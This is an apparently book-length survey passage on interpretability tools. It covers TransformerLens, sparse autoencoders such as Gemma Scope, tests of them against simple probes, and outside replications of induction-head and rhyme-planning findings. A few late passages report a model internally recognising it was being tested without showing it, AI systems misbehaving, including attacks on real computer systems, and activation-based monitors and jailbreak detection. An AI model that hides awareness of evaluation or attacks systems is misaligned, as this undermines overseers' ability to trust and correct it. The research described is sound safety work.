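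The library also centres what each component writes to the residual stream, since layer normalisation would subtract the mean anyway. TransformerLens' migration guide lists one more change, which moves a constant bias out of each attention head and into the bias of the whole layer. This is possible because a head's attention weights always sum to one, so a constant in the vectors it copies has the same effect wherever the head attends.

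Each of these steps can change the result of an experiment without changing the model's predictions. Setting a head's output to zero removes the constant in the original model but not in the rewritten one, so two researchers could ablate the same head and disagree about its importance. A direction learned from one version's activations may also fit the other version poorly.

Computers round numbers, so the predictions do differ slightly. The difference can grow in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer sends a token to only a few of its MLPs, because a tiny difference can change which MLPs the layer chooses. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a typical error of about 0.002 in the scores of one such model, Mixtral, when it runs at reduced precision. That is negligible compared with the 3.56-point average lead in the IOI task, but it could matter to someone measuring very small effects.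 The page recommends leaving the weights unmodified or using higher precision.

Mistakes in the copied architecture are more worrying. A user might easily miss one, because a model with a small error still runs and usually still writes sensible text. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.8.1 corrected a setting for how Llama 3.1 models encode word positions. Anyone who had studied those models with the library before then had studied a slightly different network. The same release added a tool for comparing the library's scores with another version's. Version 2.9.0 fixed strange outputs from the Bloom models.

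### Which models a library makes easy

Copying every architecture by hand also limited which models people could study. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* says the design is attractive because users can run the same analysis code on another model by changing the model's name. This works only for models that someone has already added. Larson, the library's main maintainer since February 2026, writes that support for new models lagged behind the field and that requests for particular models kept piling up. When version 2.0 came out, the library covered roughly two dozen model families.

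The teaching material also steers newcomers toward GPT-2 small. The getting-started page recommends Nanda's notebook on IOI as an example of real exploratory work, along with a tutorial on writing GPT-2 from scratch. A newcomer who follows this advice will have working code for the most-studied circuit in the most-studied model before choosing a research question. It is unclear how much of GPT-2 small's popularity this explains, since the model also takes little compute to run and has more earlier work to build on.

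Version 3.0 instead keeps each model's Hugging Face implementation and adds an adapter that attaches hook points with uniform names. It covers 48 architectures, and an automated test suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the original model. Keeping the original implementation removes the main source of copying errors, though a mistake in an adapter could still attach a name to the wrong activation.

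The new version also leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the old rewriting. This default is safer, but it can alter results in old notebooks. If a user updates only the line that loads the model, the predictions will be the same up to rounding, but some activations, and any results that depend on them, may differ. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the previous behaviour.

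When version 3.0 was released in April 2026, it had no equivalent of the old option for splitting a model across several GPUs. Larson listed adding one as work for the following three months. Until that was done, users could load thousands of models by name, but those that fit on a single device remained the easiest to study.

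## Published sparse autoencoders and the tests they made possible

TransformerLens can save a model's activations in seconds, but they are long lists of numbers that still have to be interpreted. Since 2023, the most popular way to do this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The code for an SAE is short, but training hundreds of them on a modern model takes a large company's hardware, so many researchers use SAEs published by others. The publishers hoped outsiders would use them to discover things about language models, and some did. Outsiders also tested whether SAEs can do anything that simpler methods can't, and the results were mostly discouraging.

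### How an SAE works

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used the form

$$f = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

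Each entry of $f$ belongs to one latent, and each latent has a direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. (The word "latent" keeps these learned directions apart from the features that the language model itself may use.) JumpReLU leaves a number alone if it is above that latent's threshold in $\theta$ and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

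where $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents and $\lambda$ is the price of each one. The average number of active latents, known as L0, is the usual measure of sparsity.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, one for how Italian a building is and one for how ancient. An invented SAE has three latents with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its biases are zero, its thresholds are 2, 3 and 4, and its encoder is

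$$W_{\text{enc}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Building | Activation | Before the thresholds | $f$ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern, in Italy | (3, 0) | (3, −1.5, 1.8) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Ancient, elsewhere | (0, 4) | (−2, 4, 3.2) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| The Colosseum | (3, 4) | (1, 2.5, 5) | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) |

Every reconstruction is perfect and uses one latent, so the loss is $\lambda$ each time. Without the third latent, reconstructing the Colosseum would require both of the others, and the loss would be $2\lambda$. Training therefore favours a separate latent for ancient Italian buildings if the data contains enough of them, even though "ancient and Italian" just combines two simpler ideas.

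The latent for Italy does not activate on the Colosseum, even though the Colosseum is in Italy. The label "in Italy" fits every building that does activate the latent, so someone who chose the label by looking at those buildings would miss the exception. Researchers call this absorption because a more specific latent has absorbed part of the general one's function.

The first SAEs used an ordinary ReLU and penalised the sum of the activations instead of the number of active latents, which makes them underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If the true strength is 5 and only one latent is active, with activation $f$, the loss is $(5 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 5 - \lambda/2$. A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't have this effect, because it is the same at $f = 4.5$ as at $f = 5$. TopK SAEs avoid the problem by keeping only the $K$ largest activations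 and dropping the penalty.

To judge how much an SAE loses, researchers compare its errors with those of a guess that always gives the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

They also run the language model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and measure how much worse its predictions get. SAEs on the residual stream consistently worsened predictions more than SAEs on the output of an MLP or of the attention heads, even though their explained variance was similar. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because every later layer reads the residual stream, while a single layer's output is only a small part of it. Neither measure shows whether the latents mean anything, and researchers have not agreed on one that does.

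### From Pythia to Gemma Scope 2

In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues described SAEs trained on two small Pythia models. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom published a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, covering the residual stream at every layer with 24,576 latents each. Bloom's training code grew into SAELens, an open library that does for SAEs roughly what TransformerLens does for models. One command downloads a published SAE with its settings, and the same analysis code works on every SAE loaded this way. Researchers can also use the library to train their own SAEs.

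By mid-2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had trained far larger dictionaries on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but outsiders could not run either model. Work on modern models had also mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer, which is not enough to trace a circuit across layers.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope that July to fill both gaps. It contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. They cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the residual stream at three layers of the 27B model. A few come from the chat version of the 9B model. The smallest SAEs have about 16,000 latents and the largest about a million. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. In total, Lieberum and colleagues used over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes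 (over 20 million gigabytes) of activations.

Training a single SAE takes much less compute. One with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At 4,096 tokens per batch, training on 8 billion tokens takes about two million batches, or roughly a day. Supplying the training data is harder, since the activations for one site in one layer of the 9B model fill about 100 tebibytes of disk. A well-equipped university group could train one such SAE, and several groups have trained their own on smaller models, but very few could have trained one at every layer.

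Llama Scope followed in October 2024, from a group led by researchers at Fudan University. It has 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents, and covers all 32 layers. Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, extends this coverage to every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adds transcoders throughout. Google DeepMind said that producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

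### What people found with them

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Javier Ferrando, Oscar Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope to study why models invent facts. They searched its latents for ones that separate names the model knows something about from names it doesn't. Some were active for known names of every kind they tried, including films, songs and cities, and others for unknown ones. In the chat version of the model, strengthening an "unknown" latent made it refuse questions it could have answered, and strengthening a "known" latent made it invent details about people who don't exist.

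The SAEs were trained on the base model, before any chat training, so chat training had apparently built refusal behavior on something already in the model. The lead authors were outside Google, but two co-authors had worked on Gemma Scope. The study depended on the release because it needed SAEs at many layers.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used an SAE latent to find labeling errors in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that people have marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent, one of a million in a Gemma Scope SAE, seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels, compared with 13% in an earlier check by native speakers. The 25% figure may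 be too high, since language models can judge grammar differently from people, but the dataset clearly contains mistakes.

One latent separated human-written from ChatGPT-written texts in a dataset quite well, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a detector trained on this dataset could score well without learning anything about style.

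In both cases, Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same problems using an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations, so the discoveries did not require an SAE. Still, they had found the problems with the SAE first, and SAEs have a practical advantage because descriptions of many published latents are already online.

### Steering

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. If a latent stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, adding its direction should make the model bring up the bridge. AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released in January 2025, compared steering with SAE latents to other ways of making a model bring up a chosen concept. It used the published Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and took its concepts from the automatically generated labels for the SAEs' latents.

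A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept ($c$), follows the user's request ($r$) and reads fluently ($q$). The final score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/q}$$

which counts as zero if any rating is zero. An answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence and ignores the question therefore gets nothing. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2.

For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting whether a text contains a concept. For detection, taking the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept worked better.

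Most of the other methods learned from labelled examples of each concept, while an SAE has to find its latents without any. The concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, which should have helped, but those labels describe which texts activate a latent. A latent that activates on text about bridges may do little to make the model write about them. Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov discarded latents that had little effect on the model's output before steering with the rest. Steering improved two- to threefold, enough to compete with methods that learn from labelled examples. AxBench's result therefore partly reflected how latents were chosen, and the published labels are a poor guide to which latents will steer well.

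Other work on changing behaviour also gave mixed results. Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge by fixing the related latents at chosen values, but simpler methods did better. Karvonen and colleagues found that switching off latents was the best way to stop a model writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when there was little labelled data. However, they used SAEs they had trained themselves, and regular expressions are an unusually clear-cut concept that should be easy for an SAE to capture. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that the same steering intervention can work on one input and fail or backfire on another.

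### Probing against simple baselines

Researchers can also use an SAE as the first stage of a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues ran each training example through the SAE and kept the $k$ latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They then fitted a linear probe to those latents alone. A probe that uses 16 latents instead of thousands of raw dimensions is less likely to fit accidental patterns, so it might do better when examples are few or unreliable.

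They tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline came from the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used published SAEs from Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from Llama Scope.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary probing methods improves results. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data, then tested it on new data. This was fairer than comparing the best of many SAE probes with one ordinary probe, since one of many probes can win by luck. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Average performance also failed to improve with as few as two training examples, or when one answer made up as little as 5% of the data.

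In direct comparisons with logistic regression, used where the validation data would itself have been misleading, SAE probes did worse when some of the training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. One task of the second kind was to detect the phrase "living room" in test sentences translated into French. The best latent had a 99% chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one in English, but only 64% after the translation. It responded to the English phrase but hardly at all to the French one, which a description such as "mentions of living rooms" would have hidden.

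These results seemed to conflict with Anthropic's report from 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones. Anthropic had used a single dataset, and had taken each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But now the SAE probe could look at the whole text while its rival saw only the last token. They gave the rival the same opportunity with a probe that learns where to look,

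$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and training sets the two vectors $q$ and $v$. The SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly misled the researchers at first, and that the improvements disappeared once they found a strong baseline. It adds that they had wanted SAEs to do better than the baselines.

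### Google DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025, the team behind Gemma Scope (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) published a similar test on a problem it cared about, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, some with added jailbreaks (text meant to get a model past its safety training). They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks not used in training. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as instructions to find synonyms for the words in a dangerous request.

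An ordinary linear probe on the whole activation carried over to new jailbreaks better than probes on a few latents, contrary to the prediction. With five or more latents, the sparse probes were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training but got worse on the new ones, while the linear probe was almost perfect on both.

Smith and colleagues wondered whether the problem lay in the published SAEs, which had not been trained on the model's own chat replies. Lee and colleagues describe a related case, in which a "refusal" feature found with chat-formatted text did not transfer to web text. So the DeepMind team also fine-tuned the SAEs on chat conversations. This noticeably improved the results, especially for probes that used a single latent, but a gap remained.

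The SAEs did help the team find flaws in the data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed those differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

People disagree about how much any of this counts against SAEs. A linear probe, unlike an SAE, is trained on examples of the exact concept it will have to detect. SAE latents are computed from the activation and lose some of its information, so they can't contain more than it does. One reader of the DeepMind post added that an SAE might have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's. Such a latent would score worse on the benchmark but describe the model more accurately. The reader suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as refusals.

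Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected more generally in the same discussion that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield better sparse probes. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. In Marks's view, a fairer test would let a person read the latents and remove the irrelevant ones. Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the latents related to gender without needing any data that separated gender from profession. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had looked.

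One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the probing study was only one reason for losing confidence. Attempts at other tasks had failed, defects such as absorption kept turning up, and the few successes seemed contrived. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, the researcher argued, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

That argument seems right, though limited. No single task was decisive, but the failures cover steering, probing and unlearning, and SAEs also did poorly in MIB, AuditBench and the Model Organism Lottery. Marks largely accepts the argument as it applies to people who hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, but personally expected something closer to a sophisticated clustering method.

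### Plausible labels for a random network

Since an SAE can have a million latents, researchers label them automatically. One language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description. A second model uses the description to guess which new texts will activate it. If the guesses are accurate, the latent counts as interpretable.

In January 2025, Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues trained their own SAEs on Pythia models and on copies of them with random weights. Latents from the random copies got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models. The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and later renamed *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The second title is better because it identifies the scores as the problem. As with probes on random networks,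 the words in the input can explain the result, because a latent that responds to one particular word is easy to describe.

An SAE on a trained model presumably finds some latents of this kind too. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a latent reflects something the model learned, and researchers need another way to identify the latents that do.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

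One possible test of a latent is whether it reappears when the SAE is retrained. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI tried this in early 2025, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by training their own SAEs and changing only the random seed. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each had only about 30% of them in common. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as the list of features the model truly uses.

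Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at what happens to individual latents. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small with the same data in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They took one SAE and checked, for each of its 16,384 latents, how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction, meaning one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

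$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match}}{95}$$

They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average was about 0.75, so this is a milder result than Paulo and Belrose's, though on a much smaller model and with a smaller dictionary. The type of SAE mattered a great deal:

| Type of SAE | Active latents (L0) | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
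|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The oldest design is by far the most repeatable and the worst at reconstruction. Researchers had spent two years improving reconstruction, and some of that improvement seems to have reduced stability. Longer training doesn't solve the problem. After ten billion tokens, about 8% of the latents in the main TopK set-up were still unstable, and that share had levelled off.

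The unstable latents matter less to the model. They are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, but switching off the unstable ones still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions. The automatic descriptions of unstable latents are also more superficial. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

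Not all of the instability is noise, however. Two SAEs can cover the same part of the activation space and divide it up differently. Suppose one uses the three axes of a three-dimensional space as its directions, and the other uses

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

These are also perpendicular to each other and span the same space. But their highest cosine similarity with any of the axes is 0.67, so none would count as a match at a cut-off of 0.7.

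Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable latents occupy fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and their subspace in one SAE approximates their subspace in another well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They placed 20 of 100 features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but matched those 20 only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that such crowding explains every unstable latent in a real model.

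Stability also distinguishes SAEs trained on a real model from SAEs trained on a random one, which the automatic descriptions could not do. When the training was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions could still score well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. This check requires several SAEs trained with different seeds, so a single published SAE isn't enough. For the largest dictionaries in Gemma Scope, only a few organisations could afford to train the extra copies.

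The most optimistic recent evidence comes from Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model has a fixed set of basic features, and show that SAEs of increasing size should then recover these features from most to least common. A small SAE's latents should therefore mostly reappear in all larger ones, SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets, and a large enough SAE should contain both a general feature and its more specific versions. They report that all these predictions hold for SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors.

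This fits the finding that unstable latents are rarer, since the rarest features would be the ones a dictionary of a given size barely has room for. It may not carry over to models that write text. Absorption can also still occur when an SAE finds both features. The invented SAE for buildings had a good direction for Italy, but it did not activate for the Colosseum.

### Choosing between designs

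SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues released in 2025, grades SAEs on eight measures, including standard ones such as reconstruction and tests for absorption, for separating related concepts and for removing knowledge from a model. The team also trained and published more than 200 SAEs in eight designs. This made the comparison fairer than one between existing releases, which differ in their models and training data as well as in design.

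The main finding was that better scores on the usual measures did not reliably mean better results on the practical ones. Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest example. They are slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grows with the size of the dictionary. Their first few latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group has to, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the latents for "Italian" and "ancient" had to reconstruct the Colosseum without help from a third latent, both would need to be active. Smith and colleagues, who were otherwise pessimistic, called this a promising sign.

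Kantamneni and colleagues used the SAEBench dictionaries to test whether newer SAE designs make better probes. Probe performance rose slightly from the first designs of 2023 to Matryoshka in December 2024, but the trend was too small to distinguish from chance.

### After the tests

Early in 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on them. A year later, the team put that basic research aside because of the negative results. Smith and colleagues speculated that the whole field had invested somewhat too much in SAEs. They still recommended using SAEs for exploratory work, such as investigating a strange failure or suggesting hypotheses about a dataset, where researchers don't know in advance what to look for and so have no labelled examples to train a probe on.

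By December 2025 the change went well beyond SAEs. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on them. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence on this thinking was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 the same month, giving outsiders their largest set of dictionaries even though the team's own priorities had shifted.

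Anthropic continued to use SAEs for longer, and its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 still describes them as a valuable tool and reports preliminary work on a new variety. But a month earlier, its researchers had introduced a competing method that reads activations without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a language model describes an activation in ordinary text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. The structure is the same as an SAE's, with a paragraph of text in place of the sparse list. Subhash Kantamneni, who had co-led the study of SAE probes, was one of the paper's lead authors.

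Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but this didn't appear in its output. Agents using the method also outperformed the alternatives at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy, not directly for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. They released trained versions for several open models, which should let outsiders test the method as they tested SAEs.

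Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining a network by breaking it into interpretable parts. It now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need explaining, including attacks on real computer systems. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult, while turning activations into text was going well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it, though it did not yet use them as a primary defence.

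Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have concluded instead that the field gave up on neurons too early. The main evidence in Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, and researchers had attributed this to superposition. Cammarata argues that the causes were faults in the architecture and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

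In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for the MLP neurons of language models, which they found sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Earlier hints of this include a 2024 study in which Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger found that published SAEs for GPT-2 small were worse than the model's own neurons at separating facts about geography. Cammarata presents the broader claim as a working hypothesis. If it is correct, researchers will be able to study many models without a dictionary, and access to the weights will matter more than access to someone else's SAEs.

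## Outside tests of closed laboratories' findings

Some of the best-known findings in interpretability come from models whose weights only their developers can access. Outsiders can't replicate such a finding and can only look for the same mechanism in an open model. If they don't find it, the original finding may be wrong, the open model may lack the mechanism, or their tools may have missed it. Outsiders have tested two of Anthropic's findings this way, one about induction heads and the other about how Claude writes rhymes.

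### Continuing a repeated sequence

Suppose a model reads the tokens "fox red nine fox". An induction head makes "red" more likely to come next, because "red" followed "fox" the first time. This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies each token to the position after it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | fox | red | nine | fox |
| Copied from the position before | – | fox | red | nine |

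At position 4, the induction head attends to position 2 because that earlier position has "fox" in the bottom row. It then raises the score of the token at position 2, "red". A one-layer transformer can't do this because its attention weights depend only on the current token and the token it attends to, and not on the token that came before "red".

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the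 same short period. A gain of 0.4 nats means giving the right token about 1.5 times the probability. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursley" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs" in the text.

Two things can appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a vector, called a key, at each earlier position. They let each head blend the key $k_j$ with the one before it:

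$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $s$ between 0 and 1. This gives a single layer the information it was missing. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from their small models. In those without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not do this for the large models, and described the evidence there as correlational.

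Anthropic published its tests for induction heads, the dimensions of its models and some visualisation code, but not the models. The tests were probably the most useful part for outsiders, because they use repeated sequences of random tokens and so anyone can run them on any transformer. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raises that following token's score.

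### Induction heads in open models

Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment and published replications by two of them with the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described induction heads in two-layer models that Redwood had studied. The Redwood team replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the damage from removing the head this undid. Attending exactly to the previous token undid 99% of the damage for the first head. For the induction head, a simple version of the matching rule undid about 65%, and matching on two tokens instead of one added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained even in a two-layer model.

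Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, ran Anthropic's test on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open model from EleutherAI, and found likely induction heads in both. Neel Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* later mapped induction heads in about 40 open models. These included small models that Nanda had trained for interpretability research, some with only attention heads, like those Anthropic had studied in private. Anyone could load them by name with Nanda's library, so outsiders no longer had to train their own. The mosaic measures where heads attend but not whether they raise the right token's score, so it covers only half of Anthropic's definition.

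The behaviour generalised to open models better than the explanation of how it works. Olsson and colleagues themselves saw signs that GPT-2 can find the right position in another way. An earlier head finds the previous "fox" and copies its position number, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. Anthropic's models couldn't do this because they don't store position numbers in the residual stream.

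Some of Anthropic's induction heads seemed to do more than copy tokens. One helped translate between English, French and German, though it scored only 0.20 on the copying test, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* identified heads in four open models that copy the meanings of whole words instead of individual tokens and are useful for translation.

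### Learning a task from examples

"In-context learning" more often means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as a list of English words with their French translations. Many researchers took Anthropic's result to cover this too, but the original data gave a reason for doubt. After the early jump, a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters had nearly the same score, although large models are much better at learning tasks from examples.

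*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested the role of induction heads in two open models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B, by removing the 1% or 3% of heads that scored highest for induction. Earlier experiments of this kind found that performance on in-context learning tasks fell considerably. But Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that effects attributed to induction heads in those experiments came from another kind of head.

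Function vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "translate into French". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the task was no longer clear. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They did this in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families.

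Induction heads and function vector heads are rarely the same heads, and in seven of the models no head was in the top 2% for both. But heads that score highly on one test tend to score fairly highly on the other, so removing the top induction heads also removes some function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage.

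On Anthropic's own measure, the result was reversed in all but the smallest models, and removing induction heads hurt the prediction of later tokens more than removing function vector heads did. So Yin and Steinhardt mostly corrected how others had read the finding, though they also found that the advantage of induction heads on this measure shrinks as models grow. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models, and induction heads mattered more in the two with unusual architectures than in the standard one.

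In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, induction heads and function vector heads matter about equally for learning from examples, so a study of small models alone would have missed the difference between them. Yin and Steinhardt also tracked heads through training and found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads, while the reverse never happens. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.

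### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests it didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green", the line's ending changed only if they made the edit at the newline. In another test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

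These features came from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million of them. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP using only the features it reads at that layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, features from earlier layers also help to predict the MLP's output. Leaving out a constant, the prediction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

where $z_k$ lists the features read at layer $k$ and $W_{k \to \ell}$ contains what they write to layer $\ell$. Something the model represents across ten layers can then be one feature instead of ten similar ones, which makes a circuit easier to read. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, note that training one for even a modest model takes days on an expensive graphics processor.

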